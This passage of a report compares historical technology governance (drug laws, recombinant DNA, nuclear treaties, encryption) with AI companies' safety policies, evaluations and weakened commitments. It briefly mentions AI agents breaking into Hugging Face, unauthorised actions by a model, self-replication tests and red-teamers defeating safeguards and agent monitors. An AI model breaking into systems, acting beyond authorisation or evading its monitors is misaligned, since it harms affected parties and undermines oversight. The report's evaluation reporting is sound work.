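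The countries with more victims took longer. In Britain, companies agreed to submit new drugs to a committee that the government set up in 1963, but Parliament did not pass the binding Medicines Act until 1968. West Germany's first general medicines law, passed a few months before the withdrawal, did not require proof of safety or effectiveness. The country tightened its rules in 1964 and adopted a full approval system in August 1976, almost 15 years after the withdrawal.

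The United States already had an agency that reviewed new drugs, so Congress only had to extend its powers, while West Germany had to create much of its system. The recent law may also have contributed to the German delay, since legislators are often reluctant to reopen a subject they have just finished with. The three countries did not act in order of how badly they were hit.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

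The comparison of warning shots mentioned earlier suggests that five conditions make an international agreement more likely. Chernobyl and COVID-19 illustrate how these conditions are supposed to work.

| Condition | After Chernobyl | After COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | The IAEA could host the talks and draft treaties | WHO could do the same |
| Clear attribution | The fallout came from one reactor | Governments disputed the origin of the virus |
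| Cross-border harm | Fallout reached much of Europe | People died in nearly every country |
| Political alignment | Both Cold War blocs wanted to restore confidence in nuclear power | Rich and poor countries disagreed, as did the United States and China |
| Available solutions | Guidelines could become treaty text | Vaccines came within a year, but countries had no agreed way to share them |

The conditions are plausible and useful as a checklist for AI. An AI accident could easily cross borders, but it might be hard to tell whether the model, its developer or its user was at fault. No international AI body has the combination of technical staff, trust and treaty experience that the IAEA had in 1986.

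The ozone case fits these conditions less well than people often assume. When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled whether CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and research aircraft were still collecting the most important evidence that month. Governments had good theoretical reasons to blame CFCs, but not the clear attribution they had after Chernobyl.

Substitutes for CFCs were also not fully available when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It did not announce that it would stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after governments had adopted the protocol. The treaty therefore helped produce the substitutes that supposedly made it possible. If this is also true of AI, waiting for reliable safety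 methods before negotiating could be a mistake, because developers may have little reason to invest in them until they expect regulation.

Attribution also means different things in different cases. For Chernobyl it means identifying the reactor, for ozone understanding the chemistry, and for COVID-19 knowing how the pandemic began. Countries could have agreed to share vaccines without knowing where the coronavirus came from. If attribution meant identifying the cause of the illness, COVID-19 would easily meet the condition, and disagreement over costs and benefits would have to explain the delay. The condition is therefore as hard to test after the event as Kingdon's three streams.

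### What a few famous cases cannot prove

The seven epidemics and environmental or nuclear disasters in the first table are too few to test five conditions. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of them. Chernobyl had all five, so it cannot show which ones mattered. Perhaps an existing agency and written guidelines would have been enough.

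The cases are also famous, often because something followed from them. They include some failures, unlike the datasets of state laws, but cases that led to action are still overrepresented. Suppose ten of 100 warning shots led to an agreement, and writers remember eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. Someone who studies the 17 remembered cases would find that 47% led to an agreement, when the true figure is 10%.

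Less famous attempts at treaties are easy to find in the records of successful ones. Watanabe mentions that by 1987 UNEP had proposed conventions on chemical accidents, modelled on the two adopted after Chernobyl. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. European and North American governments adopted a regional convention on industrial accidents in 1992, and it came into force in 2000, but there is still no worldwide treaty devoted to early warning of chemical accidents. Discussions of Chernobyl rarely mention Bhopal as a case in which the same solution was available but governments did not adopt it worldwide.

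A fairer sample would start with a list of events compiled without regard to what followed. WHO's declarations of international emergency come close. It made eight between 2009 and 2024, for swine flu, polio, Ebola (twice), Zika, COVID-19 and mpox (twice), and only COVID-19 has led to new binding rules for states. The sample is still small, and it omits SARS because WHO gained the power to make these declarations through regulations its members adopted after that outbreak.

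## Historical cases of response to new capabilities before a disaster

Scientists or governments have sometimes responded to what a technology could do before it caused the harm they feared, although most of the accidents and epidemics that led to new rules had already killed people. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with genetic engineering, nuclear technology, encryption and the Internet. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people had already proposed them as models for governing AI, so, like the famous disasters, they are not a fair sample.

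### Gene splicing

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. That June, Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Before going home, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

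| Date | Step | Months since June 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Scientists publish a letter calling for a pause | 13 |
| October 1974 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets up an advisory committee | 16 |
| February 1975 | Asilomar meeting, followed a day later by interim US rules | 20 |
| June 1976 | NIH issues full guidelines | 36 |
| December 1978 | NIH relaxes the guidelines for the first time | 66 |
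| July 1981 | NIH exempts most work with the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* | 97 |

The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), had eleven signatories, including Boyer and Cohen, whose own experiment had caused the alarm. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. They acknowledged that they were acting on a potential risk with hardly any data.

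About 150 scientists from more than a dozen countries, including the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. It deferred a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes. According to Fredrickson, only four or five people voted against the statement, and the day after the meeting NIH's new committee adopted it as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

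The full guidelines took another sixteen months. They applied to NIH's own laboratories, grantees and contractors from the day of their release (NIH, 1976). They were stricter than the rules they replaced, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

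### Why biologists could move in two years

The guidelines came 23 months after the letter, and this speed was mainly due to NIH's control of funding. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored the rules, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It did not need a vote in Congress, and researchers were used to taking direction from its committees. Most American laboratories in the field therefore came under the interim rules on a single day in February 1975, so adoption by half of them took 20 months from the New Hampshire conference.

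The scientists also gave up little by waiting. The pause covered only some experiments, a meeting to review it was already planned, and nobody had yet turned the technique into a product. A biologist who broke the pause would have had to publish the results to get credit, which would have exposed the breach.

The National Library of Medicine describes the pause as universally observed. Vermeer quotes a 2008 article by Paul Berg, the pause's main organiser, that uses the same phrase. No inspectors were checking laboratories, so a violation could have gone unnoticed. But if the claim is even roughly right, the norm was very strong. If 100 laboratories had each independently been 95% likely to comply, the chance of full compliance would have been less than 1%. For a 50% chance, each would have had to be 99.3% likely to comply.

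The response looks slower when measured from the first warning, which came five years before the guidelines. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object to a planned experiment with a virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed the riskiest part of the experiment that autumn.

### From strict rules to looser ones

Some people objected to NIH writing the rules. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in an agency regulating the research it funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council held heated hearings on experiments at the local universities. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. The NIH guidelines were part of the reason, because they eased the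 pressure on Congress (*Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*). A quick voluntary or administrative response can thus delay a binding one.

This left a gap in the private sector. The National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled the few private laboratories in the field to follow the guidelines, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes most companies as complying voluntarily. Johnson's account seems more likely, because a senator proposed a bill in 1980 to require laboratories outside the guidelines to at least notify the government of their work. Congress did not act on that bill either.

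NIH began to loosen the rules at the end of 1978, after experiments with *E. coli* had produced no harmful effects. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain, which researchers used in about 80% of all studies. By July 1981 it had exempted most work with that strain from the rules. Two prominent biologists wanted to make all the rules voluntary, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

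The NIH rules were meant to change, unlike many safety rules, which erode because they become inconvenient. The Asilomar statement had said that protection should be greatest at the beginning and that later research might show the hazards to be smaller than feared. There were still no accidents after NIH relaxed the rules, which is better evidence that the danger was small than the absence of accidents under strict rules.

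Genetics also has a case where restraint failed. In 2015, soon after biologists developed CRISPR, a much more precise gene-editing tool, scientists called for a pause on making heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Some colleagues had known of his plans and had not stopped him. Vermeer suggests that agreement was harder this time because more people had a stake in the outcome, there was more money to be made, and the dispute was about ethics as well as laboratory safety.

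### Nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1968

In 1939 a handful of nuclear physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use. Time's *Doomsday* compares this episode with the biologists' pause. The effort collapsed within months because a single French team published its results anyway.

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The bombings were a disaster for Japan, but governments then tried to prevent a different disaster, a war in which both sides had the bomb. They took the first steps quickly. The United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, in January 1946. That August, the United States passed a law that put all fissionable material under government ownership and banned sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy.

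In June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN commission. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards, and would send inspectors into every country. No great power could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls.

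Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Some American policymakers also had little reason to compromise because they expected their monopoly to last. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks were deadlocked by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

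The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers could agree to the agency because it did not require them to give up any weapons. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also created important parts of the system that later slowed it.

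Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 but stalled over how to verify it. Atmospheric tests could be detected from a distance, but underground tests could be mistaken for earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the United States wanted. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty that left out underground tests, and the Soviet Union rejected it. That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. In July 1963 the three countries took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty based on much the same idea, and they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

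The missile crisis was probably not the only cause. Public anger at radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But a nearly identical offer was rejected before the crisis and accepted after it, which is unusually good evidence that a scare can make new policy possible. The crisis is also a clear example of a warning shot, because it killed very few people compared with the war it might have become. More than 100 states had signed the treaty by April 1964, though France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere.

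The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, almost 23 years after Hiroshima. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by then. The treaty let them keep their weapons for the time being, but they had to promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. More than 90 states had joined by May 1975, when the UN had about 140 members. The treaty therefore took less than seven years from its opening to reach half of the world's states, but up to 30 years from the first use of the bomb.

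The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted better than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count in 2024, only ten had ever acquired them, including South Africa, which had dismantled its arsenal. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that IAEA monitoring applies largely to regional powers and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive.

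### Encryption and the Internet

Until the 1970s, strong encryption in the United States was largely a government matter. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. It tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding the research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that a conference on cryptography could break arms export law.

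The response was quick because the law already existed, but it angered scientists and led to hearings in Congress. The agency then discussed the problem in public for the first time. By about 1980 it had reached an understanding with academics that limited national security review was legitimate. Vermeer regards this as the period when control worked.

The agreement broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. Companies could not export encryption products above a certain strength unless the government had a way to obtain the key, so foreign competitors without these limits took some of their business. The National Research Council concluded in a 1996 report that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Within a few years, court cases and new legislation had weakened the controls, and the government largely abandoned them.

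Vermeer thinks the export controls probably did slow the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but not among the determined users who worried the NSA most. The controls also did lasting damage by leading engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into their standards. Researchers were still finding security holes caused by those options in 2015 and 2023.

The Internet never had comparable controls. Two engineers published its basic design in 1974. The American government paid for early development but left technical decisions to researchers, who circulated proposals openly and adopted those that won broad support. The government handed the main network to private companies in 1995. When it later asked the engineers' standards body to make lawful wiretapping easier, the body refused, arguing in part that this would weaken security. By then, early design choices were hard to reverse. Vermeer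 suggests, for instance, that a different design for the system that looks up website addresses might have made censorship harder.

| Case and starting date | First response | Time to wide adoption | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, June 1973 | 13 months to a voluntary pause | 20 months to rules for most US laboratories | Yes, in a much looser form |
| Nuclear weapons, August 1945 | 12 months to a US law, 18 years to the test ban | Up to 30 years for half of all states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Mostly |
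| Public-key encryption, 1976 | Less than a year, using an existing law | No worldwide rule | About two decades |
| Internet, 1974 | No safety rule | None | The norm of open standards did |

### Which analogy fits AI?

An earlier technology is a useful guide to how fast people will respond to AI only if the two are alike in the ways that made the earlier response fast or slow. Four points of comparison seem most important, and AI does not match any of the earlier technologies on all four.

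| Technology | Number of actors | Ease of copying | Commercial and military value | Visibility of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Many laboratories, mostly with one funder | Easy for trained biologists | No products yet, possible use in weapons | Good in published science, poor in secret programmes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | One state, soon two | Hard without fissile material | Mainly military | Good for tests in the air, poor underground |
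| Encryption, 1976 | A few researchers, later anyone with a computer | Very easy | High for both | Poor |
| Internet, 1974 | A few research networks | Easy by design | Low at first, later enormous | No rules to break |
| Advanced AI | A few leading developers, many users | Hard to train, easy to copy | High for both | Better for large data centres than for use |

How much a dissenter could gain affects the speed of agreement more than the number of actors does. Hundreds of biologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research in about a year, while two superpowers took 18 years to agree on a partial nuclear test ban. Emery-Xu and colleagues reject recombinant DNA as a model for AI because, they argue, self-regulation fails when the rewards for taking risks outweigh the disapproval of peers, and this is likely with AI. Vermeer adds that the biologists broadly agreed on the dangers, while AI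 researchers did not. He points out that when an open letter called for a pause in AI training in 2023, companies ignored it, including some whose staff had signed.

Vermeer treats genetic engineering as having no military use, which makes the case look easier than it was. In 1982 the advisory committee debated whether to forbid the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, and decided that a 1972 treaty already covered it. Soviet scientists had joined the consensus at Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was secretly breaking the treaty, partly with genetic engineering. The norm held where research was open but had little influence on a secret military programme. AI developers could similarly follow a norm that has little influence on armed forces.

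The main objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI can be copied. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but the end product of AI development is a set of files. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that inspection can destroy the value of a cyber weapon, which may be useless once the other side knows what it does, whereas a missile still works after someone has counted it. They also note that only specialists handle nuclear materials, while ordinary people use AI on ordinary devices. Vermeer doubts that AI will ever inspire the public fear that followed Hiroshima, and wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those for nuclear war.

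Governments took almost 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only four more countries had tested a bomb by then, because enriching uranium or making plutonium is slow and expensive. An AI model is easier to copy, and its weights could reach every country in a day. A response that was fast enough for nuclear weapons might therefore come far too late for AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a non-proliferation regime may be the necessary foundation for governing AI, because it is the only kind of international arrangement for powerful military technologies that has a strong precedent. They found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The partial test ban fits this pattern, since the superpowers could move their tests underground. Emery-Xu and colleagues also want governments to reconsider an international monopoly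 of the kind Baruch proposed, although this could erode national sovereignty.

Encryption, like AI, is easy to copy and valuable to both companies and armed forces. But Vermeer cautions that the security risks of spreading encryption were probably smaller than those people fear from AI, and that governments developed encryption first, while companies have led in AI. The controls on encryption might have lasted longer if the danger had been greater. He also questions the comparison with the Internet, because its early designers faced no obvious threat to human safety and shared a culture of openness that rival companies and hostile states might lack.

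Different stages of AI development may call for different analogies. Training the most powerful models takes many specialised chips, and Emery-Xu and colleagues describe several chokepoints in the supply chain for those chips. Rules on training can therefore target something physical, as nuclear inspections do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, controlling them is more like controlling encryption software. Rules on training would also be less effective if people could build dangerous models on ordinary computers, a possibility that Vermeer also raises.

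## How safety practices have spread among AI companies

Eleven of the twenty AI companies that promised to publish a frontier safety policy had done so within two years of OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. They did so despite competing for customers, staff and investors, and without a common funder. Most American biologists had one in the 1970s, which is why they came under common safety rules quickly. The AI companies' policies differ greatly in what they commit a company to, and some companies have since loosened theirs.

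### Twenty promises and twelve policies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. The law firm Freshfields explained that the companies also agreed to release details of their thresholds, the levels of risk they would not accept, before a summit in France in early 2025.

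The names below come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and the dates from the companies' own publications.

| Date | Companies that published a policy | Total | Share of the 20 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 | 5% |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 | 10% |
| May 2024, just before Seoul | Google DeepMind | 3 | 15% |
| Mid-2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 | 25% |
| February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | 11 | 55% |
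| Later in 2025 | NVIDIA | 12 | 60% |

The first-response time was six months from GPT-4's release, or ten months from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Half-adoption came in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4 and 27 months after ChatGPT. The month is the same even if xAI's draft is not counted.

It took nine months from the Seoul summit for half of the signatories to have a published policy, but three of them already had one at the time of the summit. Of the other 17, only eight had published a policy by the end of February 2025, and that group did not reach half until NVIDIA later published its own.

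In February 2025, six of the 15 signatories that still had no policy (40%) published one. Only five signatories had published one in the previous 17 months, and only one more did in the next ten. If companies had mainly been copying each other, more of the remaining nine should have followed. The summit deadline explains the timing better than imitation or any new AI model does.

Some signatories missed the deadline. By December 2025, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories had published no policy. IBM and Samsung had published related documents, but METR does not count these as full policies, so *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number of broken promises at eight instead of six.

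Measuring adoption only among signatories also overstates it for the industry as a whole, because these companies had promised to act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, neither signed nor published a policy. With twelve adopters, the share falls below half once the list exceeds 24 companies, so adding five more developers without a policy would be enough.

The result also depends on what counts as a policy. At Seoul the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Only six companies, or 30% of the signatories, had both.

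### Test results and outside testers

Developers often release a new model with a system card, which describes what the model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, so the first response to GPT-4 came on the day of its release. Google DeepMind published results of dangerous-capability tests in March 2024, Anthropic had done so by May, and Meta followed in July. xAI had promised to share such test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one the next month.

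Among these five American developers, adoption reached half within 14 months of GPT-4's release. This counts research papers as well as system cards, and it is easy to choose five prominent companies with hindsight.

System cards now include more information about risk, even when it is unfavourable. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

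The spread of pre-release testing by outside bodies is harder to date because companies choose whether to disclose who tested a model. In March 2024, METR was the only safety-testing organisation that had worked with leading AI companies, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. By July 2025, OpenAI named five outside bodies it had worked with, including the American and British AI safety institutes, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Another company in the survey declined to identify its testers. There are too few dates to estimate a half-adoption time.

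Outside testers may also have limited access to the models they assess. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Even a thorough test may reveal little about how a model will behave outside the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

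### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders had begun to examine developers as well as their models. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

On 12 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. He also pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day, but both companies took longer to act on it.

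Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October, 33 days later. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, which METR can publicly dispute, but it cannot veto the findings. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

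OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi welcomes the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the company's tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

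Checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments is perhaps the most useful thing an insider could do, but none of the four will do it. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Another difficulty with the arrangement is that employees may be afraid to talk. Before it signed the agreements, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

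Financial ties also complicate evaluators' independence. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

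Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI has carried out part of its pledge. Other companies may do less. Under the White House accord of late September, six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but they did not promise to give one the same access as an employee.

### Do companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 16 companies had kept eight promises they made to the American government in 2023 or 2024. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

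The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies showed no evidence. They scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies that made no such products received full marks.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the promises. If so, commitments may change their earliest adopters the least. The study could not measure that change because it had no scores from before the promises. Companies also received no credit for precautions they kept secret, a limitation that matters most for security.

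Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the contents of the twelve published policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A policy that combined the best provision on each point from all twelve would have scored 54%, so the companies could triple the median by adopting each other's best provisions.

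All twelve policies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Most had nothing on how the company would discover kinds of danger it had not thought of. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had broken a commitment.

These scores rate companies' written policies, not how safe the companies are. A company would score well for a detailed policy that it ignored and badly for a short one, even if its precautions were good. The standard is also deliberately high for a young industry. Other indices rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also covers what companies do outside their policies, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

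### Promises withdrawn or weakened

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The company made this commitment conditional in February 2026, after 29 months, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

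The argument is reasonable, but any of the leading companies could make it, and each could then justify continuing because the others were. The change also made the original promise weaker evidence that future promises will be kept. Promising to pause required no sacrifice from Anthropic in 2023, when its models were far from the thresholds, and the company dropped the commitment as keeping it was becoming a real burden. Five European countries similarly left the landmine treaty when they came to want the mines.

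OpenAI had already added a clause to its own policy in April 2025 that allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that holding back protects nobody once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors in some way, and they warn that this could lower standards across the industry. The cascade in Granovetter's riot could also work to weaken safeguards, since one careless developer may be enough to lead a second to relax its requirements, and the two together may lead a third to do the same.

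xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's limits in tests of its hacking ability. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained them.

Despite these changes, each company still counts as having a policy in the adoption table. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026. Frequent revision can be a good sign in a new field, as when biologists relaxed their gene-splicing rules because of experimental results. Anthropic, however, relaxed its promise to pause because of what its competitors might do.

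Outside testing has also suffered a setback. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Three weeks later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute might not receive the next models from either company.

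Anthropic had given no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from the British government by the time IT Pro published its article, though British officials suspected American protectionism. *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, notes that the United States had briefly restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models in June, and that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted American organisations. These facts make it plausible that Anthropic acted because of US government pressure or caution about it, but they do not prove it. The institute had also recently reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, which could have damaged relations. Anthropic had not given up outside testing, since American organisations did test the new model, but the British government had relied on a voluntary arrangement and lost its access without a vote or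 an announcement.

### Why companies copy quickly and retreat quickly

The few companies that develop the most capable models watch each other closely. Altman could match Amodei's pledge within a day because he needed no legislature and had only one obvious rival to answer. People also carry ideas between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to start what became METR, which then proposed frontier safety policies and has since reviewed the work of both companies. The companies' policies are therefore similar partly because they share a source, as happened when American states used the same template for AI in schools.

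The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, publishes guidance on carrying out the commitments. Its six members had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. They are also among the largest and richest companies studied, so membership may not be why they scored higher.

Companies also have commercial and legal reasons to adopt a policy. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and its policy concentrates on the risks to those customers. Developers also had reason to expect regulation. The promises companies made to the White House were to last only until laws covered the same subjects, and the European Union and California have since written safety policies into their rules. A company that publishes its policy early can prepare for such a law and offer legislators a model to copy.

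Most of these pressures give companies more reason to have a policy than to make it strict. A customer or journalist can easily check whether a policy exists, but needs expert help to judge its thresholds. Competition discourages companies from keeping promises once they start to cost money. Delaying a model by three months is expensive if rivals release theirs on time, and the company bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Because there are few developers, backing away from promises then spreads among them as easily as adopting them.

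### The charge of digging moats

Some critics think large AI companies support regulation because it hurts smaller competitors. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Amodei had just asked for a narrow exemption so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

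Testing a model for dangerous capabilities costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million, so requiring every developer to do it burdens small companies more. Large developers also already do much of what the proposed laws would require, so the laws would add little to their costs but may add a great deal to a new rival's.

Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt small companies. California's law places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Small companies can also publish safety policies, as the startup Magic did about half a year before Microsoft. And OpenAI and Meta opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, though they would have had reason to support it if they simply wanted barriers to competitors.

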